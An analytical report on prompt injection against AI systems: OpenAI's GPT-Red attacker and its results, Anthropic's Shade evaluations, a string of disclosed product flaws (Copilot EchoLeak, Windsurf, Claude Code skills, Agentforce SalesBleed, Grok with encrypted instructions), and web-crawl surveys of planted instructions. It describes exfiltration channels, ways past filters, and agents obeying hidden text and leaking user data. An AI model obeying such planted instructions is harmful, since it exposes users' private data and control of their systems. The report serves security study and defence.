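An attacking model can also learn to exploit flaws in the grader. In one exercise, the system prompt banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases, so some of the measured successes may be grading errors rather than failures of the defender.

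GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published training run devoted to safety. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red to the public.

### The comparison with human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, so the result is good evidence that its skill carries over to new situations, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than people.

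The 13% is more likely the success rate of individual human attacks on GPT-5.1 than the share of scenarios in which any contestant beat it. Contestants broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios, so a share of only 13% for GPT-5.1 would be surprising. GPT-Red, by contrast, could refine its attack on each scenario before submitting it.

GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. Part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from being able to test drafts rather than from self-play. The humans could also revise their attacks, but they divided their time between models as they liked, and their number of attempts per scenario was not matched to GPT-Red's. OpenAI also ran its test on an internal copy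 of the competition, where GPT-5.1's configuration may have been different.

The comparison between GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 is better controlled. With the same number of test queries, GPT-Red succeeded more often. OpenAI also gave both models the same software and ten new data-theft tasks against a programming agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, and ran each attacker three times. Both attackers made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that the training itself helped.

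Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. In these tests, OpenAI had already decided where the planted text would go and what it should achieve, so the comparisons did not measure the separate skill of finding an overlooked way into a product.

### The vending machine

GPT-Red also attacked a deployed agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise in. It had to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

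It achieved all three goals against the real agent. The attack worked by adding false details that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI says that it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards were being tested.

The result comes from a single system that the simulation closely matched, so it cannot be used to estimate a general success rate. It does show that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live agent even when the attacker does not fully know the agent's model and software. Without a simulation, a criminal would have had to practise on the live agent, where somebody might have noticed.

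Better software could largely remove this problem. Slack records which account sent each message, so the software around the agent could check the sender's authority before changing a price, without relying on the model's judgement of the text.

### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one kind of direct test, the attacker tries to make the model reveal a PIN that the developer told it to keep secret. The 0.05% figure is an average over all attempts in scenarios that OpenAI kept out of training, and it does not measure the risk from a stranger's email.

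The results for indirect injection are less impressive, though still a large improvement:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacking in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | An average per attempt, so not comparable with the 84% of scenarios for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks, tasks and types of agent kept out of training | GPT-5.6 succeeded in more than 50% of cases on each set, and 89% on the best | One set contains only the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks |
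| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded | A fixed set of old attacks |

The second row means that GPT-5.6 failed in at least 11% of cases on every set, and in nearly half on the worst set. Wallace and colleagues attribute some of the failures in their tests to wrong labels and ambiguous tasks, but they do not say how many. They also point out that they tested the model without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

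The order of training favours GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could still revise an attack during a test, but it had not trained for thousands of rounds against GPT-5.6. During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defenders caught up and recovered when it found a new strategy. The scores for GPT-5.6 may reflect one of these low points. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers, which would test this directly. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

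GPT-5.6's large gain against one attacker barely carried over to an outside benchmark, Gray Swan's fixed attack set. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as measured by Anthropic, and 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic is a competitor, but it did not write the attacks. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-Red had less training with images, since some of the scenarios involve a graphical interface.

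### Anthropic's tests with Shade

Anthropic tests its models' coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. Shade combines reinforcement learning with search and ideas from human attackers. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that none of Shade's attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding scenarios, even with 200 attempts per scenario and no added safeguards. In computer use, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. The two scenario percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later test, so 78.6% would be 11 of 14. With so few scenarios, the true share without safeguards could plausibly be anywhere from about half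 to 95%.

The high figures came from a new version of Shade. Claude Opus 4.5 had achieved a perfect score in computer use against the previous version when it reasoned step by step before acting. Anthropic then asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker, and the new version succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The earlier perfect score had therefore reflected the limits of the attacker.

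The July system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for four models, all of which reasoned before acting. Each cell in this table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use but 10 in the browser, so the scenario counts are not comparable between columns.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
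|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The first three columns show results for models without added safeguards. The last column shows results for auto mode, which has two safeguards. Probes inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

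A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Mythos 5 did almost as well as Sonnet 5 in coding, but attacks on it in the browser succeeded about 30 times as often. Step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. Without it, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often in coding (17.44%) and less often in the browser (17.8%). A company that plans to use a model in a browser should therefore look for browser results, preferably with the settings it will use.

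The coding figures probably make the newest models look somewhat safer than they are. Gray Swan optimised the coding attacker against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on the latest ones in the same scenarios. OpenAI's experiment with nine defenders suggests that an attacker tuned to one model may miss the weaknesses of another. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might achieve a success rate above 0.56%.

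In computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of 14 scenarios. The overall rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, so the attacker succeeded roughly once in 13 tries in that scenario. The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a user whose work resembles it. The probes halved the number of successes.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its September summary for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test Anthropic reports. The summary also warns that Opus 5.5 is in some cases more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Refusing a malicious user and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

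### Attackers outside the companies

Academic researchers have built automated attackers for years, usually with much less access and computing power. One common method starts with a string of text, changes a few tokens at a time, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to produce the output the attacker wants. Wallace and colleagues note that such methods often require access to the model's internals, use many queries and transfer poorly to new models. The resulting strings can look like gibberish but be very effective against the model they were made for. Penman's attack of this kind, for example, usually beat a defence that had stopped nearly all prewritten attacks.

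Attackers can easily get access to the internals of an open model but normally not to those of a commercial one, so the risk to commercial products depends largely on whether attacks developed on open models transfer to them. The evidence is mixed. The altered pictures that Ding, Xia and colleagues calculated on open image encoders often misled GPT-5 but hardly ever Claude 4.5. An attacker can therefore sometimes succeed against a commercial model without access to its internals, but success against one model is weak evidence that the attack will work on another.

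A language model that attacks by writing ordinary sentences doesn't need access to the target's internals. It only needs to query the target, which any customer of a commercial product can do. Other academic projects have trained attackers in this way, but Wallace and colleagues describe the earlier ones as limited to narrow goals and few environments. The most capable publicly described automated attackers therefore belong to the companies whose models they test, or to those companies' contractors. An outsider checking a developer's claims will usually have a weaker attacker than the developer does.

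Persistence can partly make up for this. VentureBeat cites an independent test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. The test covered jailbreaks rather than injections, and an attacker who plants text in a web page normally cannot hold a conversation with the agent. But an attacker can do so with a customer-service agent that exchanges messages with strangers.

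### Is browser injection solved?

In its headline on the July results, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers. The claim is based on the last column of the table above, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

Opus 5's perfect score with auto mode is due more to the safeguards than to the model. On its own, Opus 5 failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios, or 15 when it did not reason first. Models that failed far more often on their own did as well or nearly as well with auto mode. Mythos 5 went from 71 failures to none, and Opus 4.8 went from 81 to one.

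Not every user has this protection. Anthropic says that Cowork, the product it used for the test, always runs with the probes, but that some instances do not use auto mode. Anthropic gives no browser results for the probes alone. In coding, the probes alone reduced the number of scenarios in which Opus 5 failed from 13 to 4, so they may leave a noticeable risk in the browser too.

Safeguards can also block legitimate work. The July browser results do not include the share of users' tasks that auto mode interrupted. In February, Anthropic's updated browser safeguards produced 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic than the previous ones, while the number of scenarios in which attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded rose from one to three out of 389. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since people tend to switch off a safeguard that constantly interrupts them, but it shows that a developer may accept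 a few more successful attacks to make a product usable.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, up to 2.3% of those situations could be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. But Anthropic selected the scenarios, so this limit does not apply to other kinds of tasks or websites.

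The attackers matter even more. In Anthropic's February browser test, 0.29% of attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded without safeguards. In July, with new scenarios and attacks by professional red-teamers, the figure for the newer Opus 4.8 was 31.5%. Opus 4.8 may have been less resistant than Opus 4.6, but a hundredfold increase is hard to explain without much stronger attacks. The low rate in February did not mean that browser injection was almost solved, and later attacks may improve on July's by just as much.

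Anthropic describes the evaluation as adaptive but does not say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after seeing what auto mode's probes and classifier blocked. An attacker has to get past both, and attacks written only to fool the model might fail because they were not designed to evade these defenses as well.

The developers have reasonable answers to some objections to their tests. Anthropic argues that its tests give attackers advantages that criminals usually lack. A test attacker can optimise directly against the scenario and gets many attempts, while a real attacker does not know the details of the target and risks detection with each failure. The browser scenarios never appeared in training, and their designers ensured that the agent always saw the planted text. OpenAI similarly argues that its attackers have a good chance of finding weaknesses before outsiders do,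 because they can read the defender's reasoning, which OpenAI keeps private.

These arguments are convincing for a company's private agent, whose instructions and tools an outsider can't see. They are weaker for a browser extension that anyone can install, because an attacker can test attacks on their own copy for as long as they like. Many independent attackers may also try ideas that one team, or one model trained by that team, would never produce.

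The companies also use outside testers. Gray Swan supplies Shade, and the British and American government institutes for AI security helped build the fixed attack set that Anthropic uses. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. Outside testers make it harder to overlook an embarrassing weakness, but the developer still decides which products they test and which results appear in a system card. External evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release, for instance, but Anthropic's announcement does not link the two it names, Frontier Design and METR, to its statement that the model resists injection better than Opus 5.

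Neither company claims that the problem is solved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and it still called robustness an open problem after GPT-Red. For earlier models, Anthropic also published results from a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks on the model, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up in July. If participants could attack the browser product with auto mode on and choose the website and the goal, the bounty would test the headline result much better than another set of scenarios chosen by Anthropic.

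## Demonstrations against products in use

A developer testing its own agent usually makes sure the agent reads the planted text, but a researcher attacking a finished product has to get the text through the product's ordinary channels and filters. Researchers normally run these attacks on accounts they control, report their findings to the maker, and publish once the maker has fixed the flaw or stopped replying.

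A successful demonstration proves that a complete path to harm existed in one version of a product on one date. It doesn't show how often the attack would work, because the researcher chooses the user's request and the product's settings, and can keep trying. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), and a video of that one success doesn't show how many attempts failed.

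### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2024, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, could read its user's emails and documents, including those sent or shared by strangers. It could also search for more of them without asking and put clickable links in its answers. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, published that August, Johann Rehberger describes an email that exploited all three abilities. When Copilot processed the email, it searched for other messages and put their contents into a link. If the user clicked it, the contents went to Rehberger's server. In his tests, they included sales figures and login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

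The link looked harmless because Copilot wrote the stolen text in invisible tag characters, which earlier demonstrations had used to hide instructions to the model. Rehberger's email included an example of the encoding, so Copilot may not have been able to produce it without help.

Rehberger first reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that the weakness would matter as part of a longer attack, and on 10 February he sent a demonstration of the complete theft. Microsoft then opened a case. By 2 July the attack no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Microsoft did not answer when he asked what it had changed. The low rating was defensible because the characters do no damage by themselves, but it shows that a maker can underrate a flaw by judging it in isolation.

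A year later, the company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the same product that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse it in *EchoLeak*, using Aim's published account. Copilot could read email from outsiders alongside the user's internal files. It could not send email, but the Copilot window automatically loaded any image that appeared in an answer. An outsider's email could make Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image, and loading the image then sent the information to the attacker.

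EchoLeak got past three safeguards. A classifier for detecting injections missed the email because it read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links missed those written in one particular format. The third safeguard allowed images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. The email assistant Superhuman later had a similar gap, through a Google domain. EchoLeak's instruction was in ordinary text that a reader would not recognise as an instruction, so the attack needed no invisible characters or ciphers.

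Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, and Aim published the details on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers did not need to act.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection stealing data from a product in use. This claim seems too strong, because Rehberger had already extracted data from the same product with one click, and in 2023 he had reported a flaw in Bing Chat that involved automatically loaded images. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The term "zero-click" can also mislead, because the user still has to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve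 the email, and Reddy and Gujral assume that the email gets through the spam filter.

### Invisible instructions in programming tools

Rehberger's later reports concern instructions that programmers cannot see in their own files. Windsurf is a code editor whose assistant, Cascade, lets the user choose between several models. Cascade could read project files and tool results, and it could use some tools without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* shows Cascade opening a file that looked empty but contained an instruction in tag characters. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, Cascade followed the instruction and used its web tool.

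The test caused no harm, and Rehberger considers the invisible text less serious than the automatic use of tools. As far as he could tell, SWE-1, Windsurf's own model, could detect the invisible characters but could not yet interpret them as instructions. Whether the file worked as an attack therefore depended on which model the user had selected.

Rehberger expected the danger to grow as models became more capable. More capable models will plausibly be better at reading hidden text, but it is less clear that they will obey it more often, because some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested rarely carried out the instructions they had decoded.

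Rehberger told Windsurf about the problem on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but answered none of his later questions, so he made the problem public. Windsurf then contacted him and said it was working on fixes. By then, OpenAI generally dealt with these characters before they could affect its models, and the programming assistants Amp and Amazon Q Developer handled them in their own software.

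In February 2026 Rehberger tested an attack through skill files on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which could read any skill its user installed and run commands on the user's computer. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* describes how he added an invisible instruction to a genuine skill about security from OpenAI's public collection. When he used the altered skill, Claude Code ran the hidden command, which even a careful user would not have seen when reading the file.

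The agent could do this only because Rehberger had set it to run commands without asking for approval. Some users do choose this setting, but with approval on, the user would have had a chance to see the command. When he tried again on 10 February, about a week later, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused, so citations of the original result as evidence about Claude Code need to give its date. He did not know whether Anthropic had added a deliberate safeguard, and the claude.ai website still lacked this protection for skills.

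### Customer records in Salesforce

Salesforce's Agentforce product adds agents to the databases in which companies keep customer records. The agents could read entries that anyone could submit through a public sales contact form, look up other records, and display links or images. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the company Zenity Labs combined these abilities in an attack it named SalesBleed.

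Zenity's researchers put hidden instructions in a form. When an agent later processed the entry, it looked up company names and the sizes of sales deals and leaked them. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything. Zenity added that the instructions could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, including contacts. This is a reasonable inference about the agent's permissions, but the researchers requested only company names and deal sizes in the test.

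Salesforce learned of the flaw in June 2026 and finished fixing it on 18 August. The repair closed a gap in a safeguard that removes untrusted web addresses from the agent's output. The attack had evaded this safeguard by hiding the data in the lookups that computers make to find a website.

That safeguard resembled Salesforce's response to an earlier attack through the same kind of form. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) recounts that Noma Labs disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak in September 2025, in which commands in the form's description field gave an attacker access to customer data. Salesforce responded by stopping its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. This blocked one way of sending the data out,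 but the agent could still treat a stranger's form entry as an instruction, and a year later Zenity found another way to get data out.

In April 2026, a third company, Capsule Security, got both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio to leak data through public forms. Three teams succeeding against one product within about a year is much better evidence of a lasting weakness than any one of the attacks. The makers patched these flaws too. The OECD's incident database entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), describes the flaws as exploited in practice. This seems to refer to the researchers' own tests, so counting such entries as criminal attacks risks overstating their number.

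### Encrypted instructions to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, could read web pages at its user's request, and could run code and open web addresses without asking. It also had access to the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and earlier messages in the conversation. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes a page that contained a strongly encrypted instruction and what Grok needed to decrypt it. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Grok ran code to decrypt the instruction, followed it, and sent the user's details and messages to an outside server without any warning to the user.

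Filters that only inspect text cannot read such an instruction, because they do not decrypt it. Adversa AI also argues that a model treats the output of its own code as more trustworthy than a web page, and so is more likely to follow the decrypted instruction. The demonstration is weaker evidence for this claim. Testing it would require comparing how often Grok follows the same instruction in plain text and in decrypted form, with no filter in between. Adversa AI does not report such a comparison or a success rate.

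The lead researcher told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*) that the same method could not steal data from Google's Gemini because code running in Gemini could not contact outside websites. Gemini could decrypt the text, as Grok could, but without Grok's way to send data out, the researchers could only use encryption to get forbidden content past Gemini's filters, which is a jailbreak.

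Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer two more messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published the next day without the attack text. No later public account seems to show whether xAI has fixed the problem. On Gemini, the success rate had dropped sharply by August, even though Adversa AI had not told Google, whose flaw-reporting programme does not accept jailbreaks. Adversa AI could not tell whether new filters or a new version of the model had caused the drop.

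### How long repairs take

One of the slowest repairs was to Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individual users. It could read email and files from accounts the user had connected, fetch web pages and save notes to persistent memory. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) showed that one click on a malicious link made Copilot carry out an attacker's request and send out the contents of an email. In a separate test, hidden text in a web page changed Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary, and the change remained until the user deleted it. Greshake and colleagues had produced the same effect in 2023, but on an assistant they built themselves.

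The table gives the dates for the cases with a clear report to the maker.

| Flaw | Reported to the maker | Repaired | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, invisible data in links | January 2024, complete attack in February | By 2 July 2024 | August 2024 |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Promised after publication | 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | By 8 September 2025 | September 2025 |
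| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | August 2026 |
| SalesBleed | June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Grok | 3 June 2026 | Not by 19 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 |

The completed repairs took between six weeks and about eight months. Users were meanwhile exposed without knowing it, although an attacker would have had to find the flaw independently. This delay is one reason researchers set deadlines. Publishing early warns users and puts pressure on the maker, but it also informs criminals, so Adversa AI's decision to withhold the attack text was a sensible compromise.

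Most of these products run on the maker's servers, so a fix reaches all users at once, but outsiders can rarely check what changed. Rehberger could confirm only that his own attacks had stopped working, and a slightly different attack might still have succeeded.

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares such repairs to putting a rail beside a dangerous bend instead of rebuilding the road. The comparison fits the Salesforce cases well, but it understates the value of some repairs. Removing an outgoing channel protects the user even when the model follows the malicious instructions. Salesforce's first repair failed because it left another channel open.

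### A quiz with a hidden problem

In each of these cases, somebody could have lost data or control of a computer, or the test used a tool that could lead to such a loss. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a case in which the assistants followed unseen text but it is hard to identify a victim.

Howard prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second file also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see. This hidden text included a sixth problem (an ordinary quadratic equation), a request for the assistant to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction based on a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard gave each file to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

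Both assistants solved the sixth problem when the file contained it, and neither added a sixth problem when the file did not. Claude noted that the problem was missing from the printed page and that it had included the answer for completeness. Codex stated that it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions, but then solved the problem anyway. Neither assistant visibly complied with the other hidden requests.

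Howard ran each assistant once per version, which produced only four answer sheets. He notes that these are too few to calculate a failure rate, and that he could not control how either product processed the files. The pattern still matches what Zhang and colleagues found in a much larger test, where some defences caught commands more reliably than false information that blended into the task. A request for a signature stands out in an algebra quiz more than an extra algebra problem does.

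Howard is concerned that the file's author used hidden text to get the assistants to do more than the user authorised, which was an answer sheet for the quiz. But it is debatable whether the assistants did anything wrong, because the user asked for complete answers to an attached file and the file contained six problems. Text that software can extract from a PDF also has legitimate uses, such as letting blind people listen to a document. A human tutor who found a sixth problem in the file might well have solved it and mentioned where it came from, as Claude did.

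The result is surprising but not harmful because the extra answer cost the user almost nothing, disclosed no private information, and was easy to delete. If the file had been an order form with five visible items and a hidden sixth, and the user had told an agent to buy everything on it, the same mistake about what belonged to the job would have cost the user money. A note explaining where the sixth item came from would be much less useful after the payment than it was on the answer sheet.

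It also matters who wrote the hidden text. A teacher may decide what is in a quiz, and might hide a problem to catch students who use chatbots. The assistant's thoroughness would then harm the student, but few people would call the teacher an attacker. If a stranger had altered the file, the same sixth problem would be an attempt to influence work that the stranger had no right to influence. The assistants could not tell from the file which of these had happened, so they could only report what they found and leave the decision to the user.

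A count of how often models follow text the user has not seen includes both results that are only surprising and results that cause harm. Rehberger's Windsurf test falls between the two, because the tool call did no damage but an attacker could have used the same ability against something valuable.

### Tests that find nothing

Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, which attract little attention and are hard to interpret because a better attacker might have succeeded. The published cases are therefore mostly successes, from an unknown number of attempts. If 50 teams attack a product and one succeeds, readers will probably hear only about that one.

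In a home experiment described in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Adrian Saxton (2026) created a fake council web page about rubbish collection, with five hidden instructions and one visible note addressed to AI assistants. These included requests to email private files, run a command, and falsely say that a paid service was free. Saxton then asked his own system of agents about the collections in three ways, one of them through an agent that could send email and run commands.

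The software that extracted the page's text left out two of the six instructions, so only four reached a model. In all three runs, the system answered the question correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not follow them. Saxton confirmed afterwards that there were no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

This is useful evidence about delivery, which most experiments do not test, but weak evidence of safety. If every run had the same chance of failure, three runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. The instructions were also fairly crude. Saxton does not rely on the result, because the next page will word its instructions differently.

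Commercial interests also influence which flaws companies publicize. Adversa AI and Varonis both promote their security products in the articles that announce the flaws, which gives them a reason to choose famous products and dramatic names. In most cases, though, the product's maker confirmed the flaw by issuing a repair. CoSnitch was the third Copilot flaw that Varonis had found in 2026, which may mean that Copilot is unusually weak or that Varonis looks at it unusually often. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor way to rank products.

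Some flaws never become public. Makers often don't announce the flaws that their own staff find and fix, and criminals have no reason to publish a method that works. Microsoft said that it had no evidence of real attacks using EchoLeak, and Varonis reported the same for CoSnitch. This lack of evidence is reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed an attack. According to Varonis, the change to Copilot's memory left no trace in the records that security software normally checks, and the data theft looked like Copilot fetching an ordinary web page.

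## Hidden instructions found on the web and in email

Searching web pages and email for planted instructions is a more direct way to find out what attackers are doing. Several teams have done this since late 2025 and found thousands of such instructions. Most come from website owners who want to confuse or keep out automated visitors. Some are attempts at fraud, but there is hardly any evidence that any of these worked.

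### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They took the phrases from earlier research and reports of attacks, and added variants. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and produced 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, handling similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages.

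That is about one page per 124,000 addresses. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across an injection about every three and a half years. But agents don't choose pages at random, and injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which should reduce most agents' exposure. However, an attacker who gets a page to the top of the search results for a particular question can reach agents much more often than this average.

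The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of 24.8 million. A site that adds the same text to every page can therefore greatly affect the totals. One wording, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, including some that no web page links to. This brought the collection to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers searched these services only for pages that matched their phrases, so the additional cases cannot be used to estimate how common injections are.

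Even the number of hosts probably overstates how many people are hiding instructions. About half of the hosts had the same instruction, to repeat a fixed phrase forever, and nearly all of those had it exactly once. The most likely explanation is a single operator or a widely copied server configuration.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 80.6% of the injections themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% (220 injections) were in comments and similar posts. Most of these cases are therefore more like a no-entry sign put up by a property's owner than an attack by a stranger.

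### What the instructions ask for

The researchers grouped the injections by purpose. The shares in this table add up to more than 100% because one instruction can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 | Do not train on this page |
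| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 | Drop the current task |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 | Recommend this product |
| Obtaining data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and the next two purposes as defensive, but the distinction is not always clear. A site owner who tells a scraper (a program that copies web pages in bulk) to return random numbers may only want to keep it away, and one of the published examples combines that request with terms against using the site to train AI. However, 157 of the disruptive instructions contained commands that would do real damage if an agent ran them, such as commands to delete files or database tables.

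Nine of the 13 attempts to obtain data were requests for the system prompt, and four were requests for secrets such as access keys. At least one attempt also included a request for a limerick about cheese, which suggests it was not the work of a professional criminal. Attempts to influence hiring were more common, with 48 injections that promoted a job candidate.

Just 54 wordings account for 95% of the injections in the collection, and 99% of the injections tell the model to abandon its current task. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders should concentrate on these patterns. This would deal with the injections they found, but the 99% figure partly results from their search method, because many of the search phrases were commands to ignore earlier instructions. An attacker who planted a false refund total, as in the tests of task tampering, would use none of these phrases.

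Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. This is weak evidence of whether the practice is growing, because the sample leaves out pages that had an injection in 2024 but no longer had it by October 2025. Removal seems fairly common. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone, in some cases because a job listing had closed.

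### Where the text is and whether models obey it

About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display. Half of all the injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before the page itself, and others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. Another 2,703 were in the displayed part of the page but hidden by styling, such as text in the same color as the background. The researchers could confirm only 236 injections as visible to a person.

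Even concealment on this scale may be innocent, since a header is a natural place for a message to machines and a site owner has little reason to show human visitors a notice that doesn't concern them. Many agents also don't receive headers, because their software passes on only the text of the page.

To see whether models would follow the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each with a different injection. They supplied every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked each answer by hand.

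| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the instruction | Error instead of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters were the most vulnerable, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

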